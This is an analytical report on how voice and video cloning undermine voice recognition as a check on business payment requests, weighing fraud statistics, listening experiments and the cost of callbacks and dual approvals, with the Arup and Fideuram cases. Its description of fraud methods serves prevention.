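# The economic cost of out-of-band verification as voice and video become easy to fake

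## How payment instructions are verified, and what voice cloning changes

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the person making the request did not supply and does not control. In business payments, an employee who is asked to send money or change the account it goes to checks with the supposed sender through such a channel before acting. Companies have often skipped this step for people they knew. A finance clerk who recognised the director's voice on the telephone treated that as enough confirmation. Software that copies voices and faces has made this shortcut unsafe, and the slower checks that replace it add time to every payment, although few are fraudulent.

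### From invoice to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer owes a steel supplier $80,000. The supplier emails an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays the bills, compares it with the purchase order and a note confirming that the steel arrived. The clerk then enters the payment, taking the account number from the supplier record, the manufacturer's file of the supplier's bank account and contact details. If the company requires dual authorization, a different person must approve the payment before it is sent. Details vary, and in a small firm the same person may do all of this.

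The bank becomes involved only at this point. It confirms that the instruction came from an authorised user with enough money in the account, screens the names against sanctions lists and releases the payment. None of these steps establishes that the receiving account belongs to the steel supplier. Under Regulation J, the US rules for transfers through the Federal Reserve, a Reserve Bank may rely on a number to identify the payee (Federal Reserve, *Commentary on Regulation J*). An instruction with the right name and a thief's account number can therefore send the money to the thief unless somebody checks that the name and number match. A false change to the supplier record is worse than a false invoice because it redirects every later payment too.

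Large US transfers commonly travel over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for moving money between banks. According to *Fedwire Funds Transfer*, a practitioner's reference page, settlement is irrevocable once the Federal Reserve has processed the payment and credited the receiving bank, which can then post the money to the payee immediately. This finality lets a supplier who sees the money arrive ship the goods without worrying that the payment will be reversed. It also means that a payer who discovers a fraud an hour later can only ask for the money back.

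The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), in *Business Email Compromise* (2024), tells victims to contact their bank at once and request a recall, with any indemnification documents the banks require. Banks differ in how much they help. A recall is of little use once the thief has moved the money on, and FBI IC3 found that in 2023 stolen money often passed through intermediary banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Faster payment systems leave less time for a recall. The Federal Reserve (2022) designed its FedNow Service to settle payments in real time at any hour of any day, so a transfer made on a Saturday night can settle immediately instead of waiting until Monday, when someone might have noticed it.

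### Fraud by instruction

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which someone poses as an executive, supplier or adviser, usually by email, to get a company to send money to the wrong account. Often the fraudster has broken into a real mailbox, so the request comes from the correct address and may appear in a genuine conversation. JD Supra's *Business Email Compromise* describes several variants. In the "supplier swindle", the fraudster poses as an established supplier and asks the company to pay an invoice by wire to a different account. In another, the caller claims to be a lawyer handling a confidential, urgent matter, often at the end of the business day or week. The FBI's IC3 recorded $3 billion in BEC losses in 2025.

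Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is the British term for fraud in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer to accounts that the fraudster controls (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams performance report*, 2026). The term overlaps with business email compromise (BEC). BEC refers to the impersonation and APP fraud to the way the money is sent, so a British company that pays a fake supplier has suffered both.

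In either case an authorised employee sends the money, using a real password from the usual computer, so the company can lose the $80,000 even if the bank's login security works perfectly. Preventing the loss requires checking the instruction itself, to confirm that the person who appears to have asked for the payment really did.

### What makes a channel out-of-band

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals with people logging in to accounts. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describes an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the verifier can address individually and reach over a channel independent of the one that carries the login. The person proving their identity must possess and control that device. A bank uses this method when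 it sends a code to a customer's phone during an online login. Applied to a payment, the verifier is the company about to pay, and the supplier or executive who supposedly made the request must prove their identity.

Now suppose the clerk receives an email in the name of the steel supplier's account manager. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks, attaches the new details, and asks the clerk to ring a mobile number to confirm. When the clerk rings, a familiar voice confirms the change. The clerk has used two channels, email and telephone, but has verified nothing, because whoever wrote the email also chose the number. A video link in the same email or a follow-up text message would be no better. If the clerk had instead rung the number already in the supplier record (a callback), the real account manager would have answered and known nothing about a new bank.

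That protection depends on the phone number on record being correct. If a thief persuaded someone to change the supplier's number a month earlier, the callback will reach the thief. NIST deals with the equivalent problem by treating a change to a pre-registered phone number as the binding of a new authenticator, which must meet the same rules as adding any other login device. It also bars email as an out-of-band channel.

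NIST also no longer accepts a scheme in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve", because attackers sent repeated requests until the user approved one to stop the nuisance. The user must now transfer the code from one channel to the other. By the same reasoning, a supplier who reads out the new account number gives better evidence than one who says "yes, that was us". NIST classes out-of-band authentication as not phishing-resistant, even when the channel is properly separate.

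The FBI's IC3 recommends using a secondary channel, two-factor authentication or both to verify any request to change account information. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) told customers to verify unusual requests through a separate channel even when the person asking seems genuine. That last condition is demanding because people used to skip the check when the person seemed genuine.

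### Why a familiar voice was a cheap check

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the simplest form of the old reasoning, in which an employee follows instructions given over the phone because they recognise the boss's voice. Some banks turned the same idea into a procedure, and Barr notes that their identity checks often use voice detection.

Recognizing the director's voice took the clerk a few seconds of a call that was happening anyway, and it required no extra effort from the real director. But an impostor had to find a mimic who had studied the director, could improvise under questioning and was willing to commit a crime. A known face in a video meeting was even harder to fake. The check did not need to be especially accurate as long as few people had the means to attack it.

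Synthetic media, meaning audio, video or images generated or altered with AI, removes most of that expense. Voice-cloning software uses an encoder to extract the characteristics of a voice from a recording, and a decoder to apply them to new text or to someone else's speech. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the commercial service ElevenLabs offered instant cloning from $5 a month. It also reports that the magician who used the service to fake President Biden's voice for a robocall to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 received $150.

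Recordings to clone from are also easy to find, at least for senior people. A clone needs at most a few minutes of speech, and an executive who has given an interview already has that much in public. Barr points out that the most valuable targets often have the largest digital presence. Another attempt generally costs a fraudster little, and its failure matters little, but a single success can cost the victim a great deal. The engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million through one faked video meeting in 2024.

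### Whether listeners can hear the difference

This would matter little if people could hear that something was wrong. Two experiments tested voice recognition by playing people pairs of clips and asking whether the same person was speaking in both.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 US residents and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that some of the voices might be artificial. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used recordings of 100 American public figures and clones from a different commercial system, and collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person".

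| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real clips of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners rejected the clone in 41% of responses, but they also rejected 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were real. A payer needs to know how much more often the real person passes than an impostor does. The real person passed about 9 times as often as another human in the first experiment and 2.7 times as often in the second, but only about 1.2 times as often as a clone in both.

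If one urgent payment request in a hundred is fraudulent, a clerk who recognises the caller's voice can lower the estimated chance of fraud from 1% to about 0.1% when recognition favours a genuine caller by 9 to 1, but only to about 0.8% when the ratio is 1.2 to 1. These ratios are rough, because one column reports medians and the "different people" were ordinary speakers with broadly similar voices or backgrounds, whereas a criminal would have looked for a mimic. Still, the drop from 9 to 1.2 is large enough that substantial corrections would not eliminate it.

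Staff would probably also struggle to detect a clone by listening for signs that the voice is artificial. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested clones made from about four minutes of speech each. Their 50 listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added some more obviously artificial voices, those figures rose to 70% for the clones and 72% for the real voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put average detection of fake audio at 62%, although that estimate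 rests on only eight effect sizes.

Errors on real voices deserve as much attention as errors on clones. At Barrington and colleagues' rates, a finance department that relied on its staff to spot fakes by ear would let through about four clones in ten and challenge roughly a third of its honest callers. Each of those challenges is a false alarm that stops or delays a legitimate payment. Awareness training may not help much. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on clips of scam-call scripts, and they classified an average of 6 in 16 correctly, fewer than the 8 expected from guessing. People with earlier phishing education still got an average of 9.6 wrong. Listeners' measured sensitivity to the difference was close to zero, so they seem more likely to have been guessing than systematically confusing real and cloned voices.

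The best objection to all these experiments is that a clerk who has worked for the same director for ten years knows that voice better than the listeners knew the voices they heard. In 78% of Tang and Groh's judgments, the listener had not correctly named the speaker, and Lavan and colleagues used voices from a research database. The evidence on familiar voices is limited and mixed. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged celebrity clips correctly 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not significant. But the study had only 28 listeners, and it cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones.

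*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared 47 people who knew the speaker with 47 who did not. Those who knew the speaker rated clones as less trustworthy than real recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Close colleagues probably keep some advantage over strangers. The experiments used clean recordings, so they did not test whether that advantage survives a poor phone line and a caller in a hurry. They also left out live conversation, which might expose a clumsy fraudster. An accounts clerk typically deals with many suppliers whose voices are barely familiar.

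A payer who can no longer rely on recognizing a voice or face needs another form of verification, such as a callback, a second approver, an automatic comparison of the payee's name with the account, or a delay while the bank investigates. Barr thinks customers "ought to expect and appreciate a little friction". That friction adds up because each check applies to every payment it covers, and nearly all of those payments are legitimate. At five minutes each, 10,000 checks a year take more than 800 hours of staff time, not counting delayed supplier payments and lost sales. Together, these burdens are the friction cost of verification, and the people who bear it may not be the people who would have lost the $80,000.

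## What the fraud data show

How much checking is worth paying for depends on how much money fraudsters take and how often they use a cloned voice or face to take it. Three sources provide data for 2025. The FBI collects complaints from victims, an association of finance staff surveys companies about the attacks they met, and British banks report confirmed cases in which a customer lost money. These sources are most useful for checking one another. Their totals can't meaningfully be added together because the first counts complaints, the second companies and the third bank accounts.

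### Complaints to the FBI

Anyone who loses money to internet crime can file a complaint on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and IC3 notes that police often direct victims there. FBI analysts review complaints as they see fit, give each one a single crime type and adjust the reported loss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 business email compromise (BEC) complaints for 2025, with losses of $3.047 billion.

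| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average BEC loss | Losses from all internet crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | $20.9 billion |

BEC losses rose 10% in 2025 but were only 3% above their 2023 level, a smaller rise than general inflation over those two years. Losses from all internet crime grew by 67% in that time, so BEC's share fell from about 24% to 15%. The average BEC loss also shrank. On these figures, BEC doesn't look like a crime that a new tool has transformed, although better controls could have offset such a tool's effect.

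Individuals, rather than companies, may account for most of the 2025 increase. Complainants aged 60 or over reported $568 million in BEC losses, up from $385 million in 2024, which is about two-thirds of the total rise. The FBI's definition of BEC covers individuals as well as businesses, and its examples include home buyers who wired the purchase money to someone posing as their lawyer. But the older group also includes people who file on behalf of a company, such as a 65-year-old finance director, so the split between households and firms is unknown.

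For 2025 the FBI also published figures for complaints labelled "AI Related". It applied the label to 135 BEC complaints with losses of $30.3 million, or 0.5% of BEC complaints and 1% of BEC losses. The FBI did not record this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't yet show a trend.

The label means only that the report mentions artificial intelligence. A clerk who believed a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI in a complaint, and the listening experiments suggest that most people believe a good clone. The company might later learn that the director never made the call, but without a recording it could not easily tell a clone from a human mimic. A well-written email leaves even less evidence of how the fraudster produced it. For these reasons, the true AI figure is very probably higher than $30.3 million.

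The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud, where complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI says this gap shows that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap does not prove it, because it would also appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

Some errors inflate the figure instead. A victim may blame AI for an ordinary confidence trick, perhaps because falling for a deepfake is less embarrassing than falling for a misspelt email. The AI label also covers far more than synthetic media. The FBI's description of how criminals use AI in BEC begins with chatbots that imitate a chief executive's emails, and then turns to voice cloning. An unknown part of the $30.3 million therefore involved no fake voice or face.

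The figure is also based on only 135 complaints. The average AI-labelled BEC loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all BEC, but a few large frauds could account for the difference. A single loss the size of Arup's $25 million would have nearly doubled the year's total for AI-labelled BEC.

### What corporate treasurers met

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate treasury and finance staff, surveys companies each year about both attempted and successful fraud. In January 2026 it sent its *Payments Fraud and Control Survey* (AFP, 2026) to treasurers, cash managers and similar staff among its members and prospective members, and received 465 replies covering events in 2025. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, sponsored the survey, though AFP kept responsibility for the questions and conclusions.

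Of these organizations, 76% experienced attempted or actual payment fraud, and BEC was the most common form of attack. AFP says BEC affected 74% of all organizations, which it calls a significant increase on the two previous years. But the matching chart covers only organizations that experienced fraud. If the chart is right, BEC affected about 56% of all respondents.

Deepfakes were much rarer. Of the organizations that experienced fraud, 7% named a deepfake attempt as a source. If everyone answered the question, that is about 25 companies, or 5% of all respondents. The rate rose with company size, from 5% of companies with revenue under $1 billion to 8% of larger ones, and to 13% of the large companies with more than 100 payment accounts.

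That last figure is uncertain because, as AFP warns, the group had fewer than 100 members. Going by the survey's percentages, roughly seven companies in it reported a deepfake. It is still plausible that large companies encounter more deepfakes, since their executives have plenty of recorded speech and many of their employees have never met them. The same group also reported fraudulent live phone calls more often (13%, against 8% overall), so fraudsters may simply telephone large companies more.

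The survey question could have led to both overcounting and undercounting. AFP's examples of a deepfake attempt include "vishing", which ordinarily means any phishing by telephone, so a treasurer could have ticked the box for a call from a fraudster using his own voice. Respondents could not report a deepfake that went unnoticed, and treasury staff may never hear of a suspicious call that an accounts clerk cut short.

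Small changes in a question's wording affect the survey results. When AFP asked about types of imposter fraud, 30% said that fraudulent phone calls had targeted them, but only 8% named live calls as a source of payment fraud. The deepfake figure also counts companies that encountered at least one attempt, whether or not they lost money, so it isn't comparable to the FBI's 1% of losses. In AFP's view, deepfake technology has not yet had a widespread direct impact on payment systems. Among organizations that had encountered deepfakes, audio impersonation was more common than faked video or images.

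### British bank records

British banks' figures avoid some of these problems because the banks investigate each case instead of relying on a victim's description or a treasurer's memory. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, collects the data from its members under agreed definitions and does not estimate missing cases. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) includes a case only when the customer lost money, and it gives losses before any recovery.

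Two of its eight categories of APP fraud closely match the frauds that a callback is meant to stop. In CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior executive and asks for an urgent payment. Invoice and mandate fraud is the British term for the supplier swindle, and it also includes frauds against consumers who are paying a solicitor or builder.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
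| CEO fraud, losses (£ million) | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| CEO fraud, cases | 357 | 461 | 432 | 411 | 277 | 197 |
| Invoice and mandate fraud, losses (£ million) | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Invoice and mandate fraud, cases | 4,721 | 4,330 | 3,340 | 3,110 | 2,361 | 2,305 |
| All APP fraud on business accounts, losses (£ million) | 73.3 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 84.9 | 75.6 |
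| All APP fraud, losses (£ million) | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Losses from CEO fraud, the category where impersonations using a cloned executive's voice or video would most likely appear, fell by 53% in 2025. Invoice and mandate losses fell by 4%, while total APP losses rose by 19%. The increase came entirely from personal accounts, where losses grew by £102 million. Losses on business accounts fell by 11%.

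CEO fraud losses were higher than in 2020, although UK Finance's foreword calls them a record low. The number of cases was the lowest in the series and had fallen every year since 2021. That decline is better evidence than the halving of losses because, with about 200 cases a year, two or three large frauds can change total losses by millions of pounds.

### Why the British figures fell

UK Finance credits better controls. It distinguishes between frauds that divert a payment meant for somebody legitimate and frauds in which the victim pays the intended person, who is a fraudster. A payee-name check or a warning on the payment screen may catch a diverted payment, but it does little for someone convinced that a fake investment firm is real. In 2025, losses fell in all four categories of diverted payment. Losses in the other four categories rose by 35% in total, and each reached a record. Controls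 that work only on diverted payments would produce this pattern.

The main recent change in British policy was the rule, in force since October 2024, that payment firms must reimburse eligible victims of APP fraud. This gave the firms a stronger reason to prevent it. Regulation Tomorrow's *payment fraud falls by 73m following psr reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review for the Payment Systems Regulator that found the APP policies reduced losses and brought net benefits in their first year. But invoice and mandate cases had already halved between 2020 and 2024. The rule also covers only consumers, charities and the smallest businesses, so it gave payment firms no direct reason to protect large companies from CEO fraud. Large companies may still have benefited if the firms bought software to protect the customers the rule covers.

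UK Finance also publishes no figure for APP fraud that banks or customers stopped. A fall in completed cases could therefore mean that companies caught more attempts or that criminals made fewer. In its foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-detection firm BioCatch reports 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions. That makes a general fall in attempts unlikely, but BioCatch attributes the rise to social engineering in general and gives no figure for CEO fraud.

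Criminals may instead have moved to easier targets. Investment scam losses grew by 40% to £221.5 million, many times what CEO fraud ever brought in. On business accounts, CEO and invoice fraud fell by £10.6 million in 2025, while all other APP fraud rose by only £1.3 million. This partial evidence suggests that criminals who gave up impersonating suppliers and executives did not find another way to trick the same companies into paying, and that if they moved, they moved to consumers.

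Even that is hard to show, because victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded, and UK Finance records the loss when a bank confirms the fraud. Some of the scams counted in the 2025 surge therefore began before CEO fraud fell.

Later figures show the same shift continuing. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organizations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the same period, a record for a first half, and attributes the rise to account takeover and identity fraud. In an account takeover, the criminal gets into the account and sends the money himself, so he doesn't need to deceive an employee about the payee.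 Some former CEO fraudsters may have switched to this method, but case counts don't identify them.

Unreported fraud is a weaker explanation for the fall. The reported figures are certainly too low. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) says the true scale of fraud is far greater, and companies have reasons not to disclose that their finance staff were deceived. But underreporting can only explain a fall if it gets worse. CEO fraud cases dropped by 29% in 2025, so if the real number had stayed the same, the share reported to banks would have had to drop by 29% in a single year, and nothing in the data suggests that it did.

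The data also omit some payments, which is a more serious gap. The list of contributing firms does not include Revolut or Wise, which both hold business accounts. The British figures also exclude British companies' losses from accounts at foreign banks. Arup, a British firm, lost about £20 million through transfers made by its Hong Kong office. That is more than UK Finance's entire total for CEO fraud in 2024, so the total cannot include it. If synthetic media is most useful against multinational companies, where staff in one country take orders from executives in another, national bank data will tend to miss the largest cases.

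The data do include payments sent abroad from British accounts. APP losses on international payments rose by 40% to £69.6 million in 2025, while the number of such payments doubled. UK Finance does not break these down by type of scam, so these losses could as easily come from investment scams as from redirected invoices.

Better controls probably explain much of the long decline in diverted payments, and the rest is consistent with a shift towards consumers. The sharp drop in CEO fraud losses in 2025 may also be partly due to chance. The figures do not support the claim that cloned voices have caused a wave of CEO fraud against British bank customers.

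### Looking for voice cloning directly

None of these official sources counts voice-cloning fraud against businesses, and UK Finance has no category for AI. According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance believes that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. City AM links scammers' use of AI to the two-thirds of APP cases that began online, but that share fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025, whereas its argument would lead us to expect a rise.

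UK Finance's data on where scams begin provide an indirect test of whether voice cloning has surged, since cloned voices usually reach victims by phone. Scams that began through telecommunications (calls and texts) accounted for 45% of APP losses in 2022 and 28% in 2025, whereas a surge in voice cloning should have raised that share. However, the figures cover only a subset of cases and rely on victims' accounts, which UK Finance cannot check. The share of losses with no identifiable origin also rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, which could account for the whole decline in the telecommunications share.

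Telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal rings the bank, pretends to be the customer and moves the money without the customer's involvement, gives clearer evidence about voice clones. Losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, when they should have grown if clones were regularly defeating banks' voice checks. UK Finance partly credits voice-recognition software, but also notes that fewer customers now bank by telephone. Software that compares voiceprints may detect clones better than the human listeners in the experiments did, or criminals may prefer other methods.

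The closest thing to an official count is the FBI's figure for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025. The FBI says the callers use voice cloning, but criminals ran the same scam with human voices for years before cloning software existed, so some of the losses may not involve it. Many victims also never learn how the caller imitated their relative.

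The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) cites research in which 38% of fraud victims never told their payment provider or any authority. That rate probably does not hold for companies and for every size of loss, but if it did, official totals would miss more than a third of cases, in addition to any failure to recognise AI's role in the cases that were reported.

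Payment firms in Ireland reported €179 million in fraudulent payments in 2025, up from €141 million in 2024. About one payment in 10,000 was fraudulent. APP fraud made up €74.9 million of the total. The Central Bank of Ireland gives this share as 45%, although the amounts it publishes work out at 42%. Both are well above the 35% recorded in 2024, so fraud in Ireland, as in Britain, is shifting towards tricking customers into paying. The figures do not separate companies from consumers or identify CEO fraud. The average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,412, against £28,000 for a case of CEO fraud in Britain, so most of these transfers were probably not attacks on corporate treasuries.

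### The $40 billion forecast

Articles about deepfakes often quote a forecast instead of a count. Deloitte's Center for Financial Services projected in 2024 that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast covers fraud in general, though readers often take it as a forecast of losses to AI fraud. Nobody had recorded $12.3 billion of AI fraud in 2023. Deloitte drew on the FBI's complaint data, and its starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind, including investment scams, ransomware and undelivered goods. Deloitte projected that this broad total would grow by roughly a third a year and attributed the growth to generative AI.

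The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, close to the roughly $22 billion implied by steady growth from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. But the sources of that growth give little support to the idea that AI is driving it. Investment fraud, much of it through cryptocurrency, supplied about half of the $8.4 billion increase in the FBI's total since 2023. BEC supplied about $100 million, or 1%. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in 2025, about 4% of all losses, and most of that was investment fraud too. Even if the total reaches $40 billion in 2027, it will not show that AI caused the rise, and it will be almost no use for estimating how much companies lose to cloned executives.

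### How large the share could be

The American data suggest a rough minimum for AI's share of BEC losses, about 1%, but no maximum. The true share depends on how often victims notice AI and mention it. If complainants mentioned AI for one of every ten dollars lost to AI-assisted BEC, the true figure would be about $300 million, or 10% of BEC losses. For AI to account for half of all BEC losses, they would have to have mentioned it for only one dollar in fifty. That is conceivable if the AI was a chatbot used to tidy up an email. It is much harder to believe of faked calls and video meetings, because the real executive eventually denies having taken part, which leads people to ask who did.

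Britain's fraud categories limit the share of recorded losses that could be due to synthetic media. If every case of CEO fraud in 2025 had used a cloned voice or face, synthetic media would account for 1% of authorised push payment (APP) losses. Adding every case of invoice and mandate fraud, most of which need only a convincing email, would bring the figure to 8%. This limit covers only losses that the contributing banks recorded as CEO or invoice fraud, so it offers little reassurance to a multinational with accounts around the world.

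Neither calculation measures the threat companies would face if they stopped checking. When a callback exposes a cloned voice, the company loses nothing and the case never enters the British figures. Low losses could mean that few criminals use clones, or that companies already use a lot of staff time to defeat them.

The uncertainty about AI's share is also less important to a finance department because a callback exposes a false change of bank details whether the fraudster used a cloned voice or only a stolen mailbox. A company deciding whether callbacks are worth their cost should therefore compare that cost with its total exposure to business email compromise (BEC), not only with its exposure to cases reported as involving AI.

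## Second approvals, and how cloned executives got past them

A company that can no longer trust a familiar voice may turn to dual authorization, hoping that the second approver will notice what the first missed. This is reasonable when the two people judge the request separately, but criminals who impersonate executives try to prevent that.

### How a payment gets its second approval

To pay the $80,000 steel invoice, the clerk logs in to the bank's payment system, enters the amount and the supplier's account number, and submits the payment. The system stores it and alerts a finance manager. The manager logs in with separate credentials, compares the payment with the invoice and the purchase order, and approves or rejects it. In a well-configured system, nobody can approve a payment they entered themselves, even if they have permission to do both.

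Dual authorization is part of a broader rule, separation of duties, under which no single employee controls a whole payment. One person maintains the supplier record, another enters payments, a third approves them, and someone outside that chain compares the bank statement with the company's books. Companies have long used the rule to guard against theft by staff, because a dishonest clerk who cannot release money alone has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt. But a clerk deceived by a fake director passes the request on in good faith, and the manager approves it because he or she trusts the clerk, so the money leaves without anyone in the company acting dishonestly.

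Companies usually add approval limits. Suppose the steel buyer lets a finance manager approve payments up to $100,000 and sends anything larger to the chief financial officer. The chief financial officer knows the company's plans and can tell whether an acquisition is really under way, but has less time and may never have dealt with the supplier.

Splitting a payment can get around an approval limit. Two payments of $75,000 need only the manager's approval, while a single payment of $150,000 would need the chief financial officer's. Staff sometimes split payments innocently, to avoid waiting for a busy executive, so the pattern doesn't prove fraud. A payment system can address this by applying the limit to the total sent to one payee over several days. If the money goes to several payees, the company also needs a cap on how much the same two employees can release in a day. Both controls will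 also stop some ordinary payments, especially at the end of the month, when many bills fall due.

### What two approvers catch

Suppose a clerk and a manager must both approve each request, and each, working alone, would miss 30% of fraudulent ones. If their errors are independent, the manager misses 30% of the frauds that got past the clerk, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if whatever fools the clerk tends to fool the manager too, the manager might miss 80% of those frauds, and together they would miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Out of 100 frauds, the clerk misses 30, and the manager stops 21 of those if their errors are independent but only 6 if they are correlated.

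The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(clerk misses) × P(manager misses, given that the clerk missed)

The manager's overall miss rate does not measure how much a second approval adds. Suppose the clerk and the manager each miss 30% of all frauds, but the manager misses 80% of those that fooled the clerk. The manager must then catch about 91% of the frauds that the clerk also caught. That manager would do well in most tests but add little, because the clerk would have stopped most of the frauds the manager catches.

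Extra signatures do not solve the problem cheaply. The table assumes that each additional approver misses the same share of the frauds that got past the earlier ones.

| Number of approvers | Frauds missed if errors are independent | Frauds missed if each later approver misses 80% of what got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 19% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 7.9% |

A company would need seven approvers with correlated errors to do better than two with independent errors. Even seven is probably too few, because a request that already carries three signatures looks safer to the next approver than one that carries none.

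A second approval can also make the first person less careful. If the clerk and the manager each relax because the other is checking, and each now misses 55% of frauds, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, even if their errors are independent. The company would then be paying two people to catch about as many frauds as one careful person did before. These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of real finance departments, but over a wide range of values, the correlation between the approvers' errors matters more than the number of signatures.

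### What a second approval costs

The labour cost of second approvals is modest for a large company. Suppose a manufacturer makes 50,000 supplier payments a year, worth $400 million, and a manager spends two minutes approving each. That takes about 1,670 hours, or $83,000 at $50 an hour including overheads. If 1,000 of the payments also need ten minutes from an executive whose time costs $150 an hour, that adds $25,000. The total of $108,000 is a little over $2 a payment, or about 0.03% of the money sent.

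If the manager wrongly queries 1% of legitimate payments, and each query takes 20 minutes to settle, the company spends another 167 hours a year on false alarms. Payments also wait when an approver is ill or travelling, so the company needs deputies with their own credentials and enough knowledge to use them properly.

Approving payments in batches reduces many of these costs. A manager who spends five minutes on each batch of 100 would review all 50,000 payments in about 42 hours a year, at a cost of roughly $2,100. But that leaves three seconds per payment, enough to spot an absurd amount but not to compare an account number with an invoice. A company can report that every payment had two approvers while spending almost nothing on the second approval.

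In a firm with one bookkeeper, the second approver is nearly always the owner, because hiring someone just to approve payments would cost far more than a few hours of work could justify. At two minutes each, 1,000 payments a year would take 33 hours of the owner's time. The owner may be on a building site or a plane when a bill falls due, and may be tempted to leave the second password with the bookkeeper, who could then approve payments alone. A sensible compromise is for the owner to approve only payments to new payees and changed accounts, which would take less than two hours a year if there were 50 of them.

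The small firm does have one advantage when a fraudster imitates the owner's voice and tells the bookkeeper to send money. The payment appears on the real owner's phone for approval, and the owner knows at once that it is fraudulent. In a large company, the imitated chief executive may not approve payments, so the people who do have to judge the request second-hand. The small firm loses its advantage when the fraudster poses as a supplier, because the owner knows no more about the new bank account than the bookkeeper does.

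### Arup: a meeting that settled an employee's doubts

The $25 million fraud against Arup in 2024 began with a message to an employee in Hong Kong about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious until an invitation to a video meeting arrived, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). In the meeting, a fake video showed the chief financial officer confirming the request.

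The employee's suspicion of the message was a working check, but the fraudsters overcame it with a meeting, a second channel they also controlled, which offered what looked like stronger evidence. Hong Kong police said at the time that the employee made 15 transfers, averaging about $1.7 million each, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Checking before the first transfer would have prevented the loss, and checking after the second would have prevented most of it.

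Someone may have split the money into fifteen transfers to keep each below an approval limit, but fraudsters also spread money across accounts so that they don't lose it all if one is frozen. Whatever the reason, a rule that added up one employee's payments to new payees would have flagged the payments well before the total reached $25 million.

### Fideuram: an order from the chairman

The case of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, shows how little protection a second person can add when the first is senior enough. In February 2026 the bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A senior partner at a well-known law firm then appeared to phone and confirm the instruction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed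 sources who said the callers had cloned the lawyer's voice. The chairman told the finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million left the bank, mainly for China and Hong Kong. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

The request was unusual but not absurd. The message hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, and according to Il Post, sums near €100 million are normal for this kind of operation at a bank that manages €450 billion. An approver who checked only the amount would have had little reason to object.

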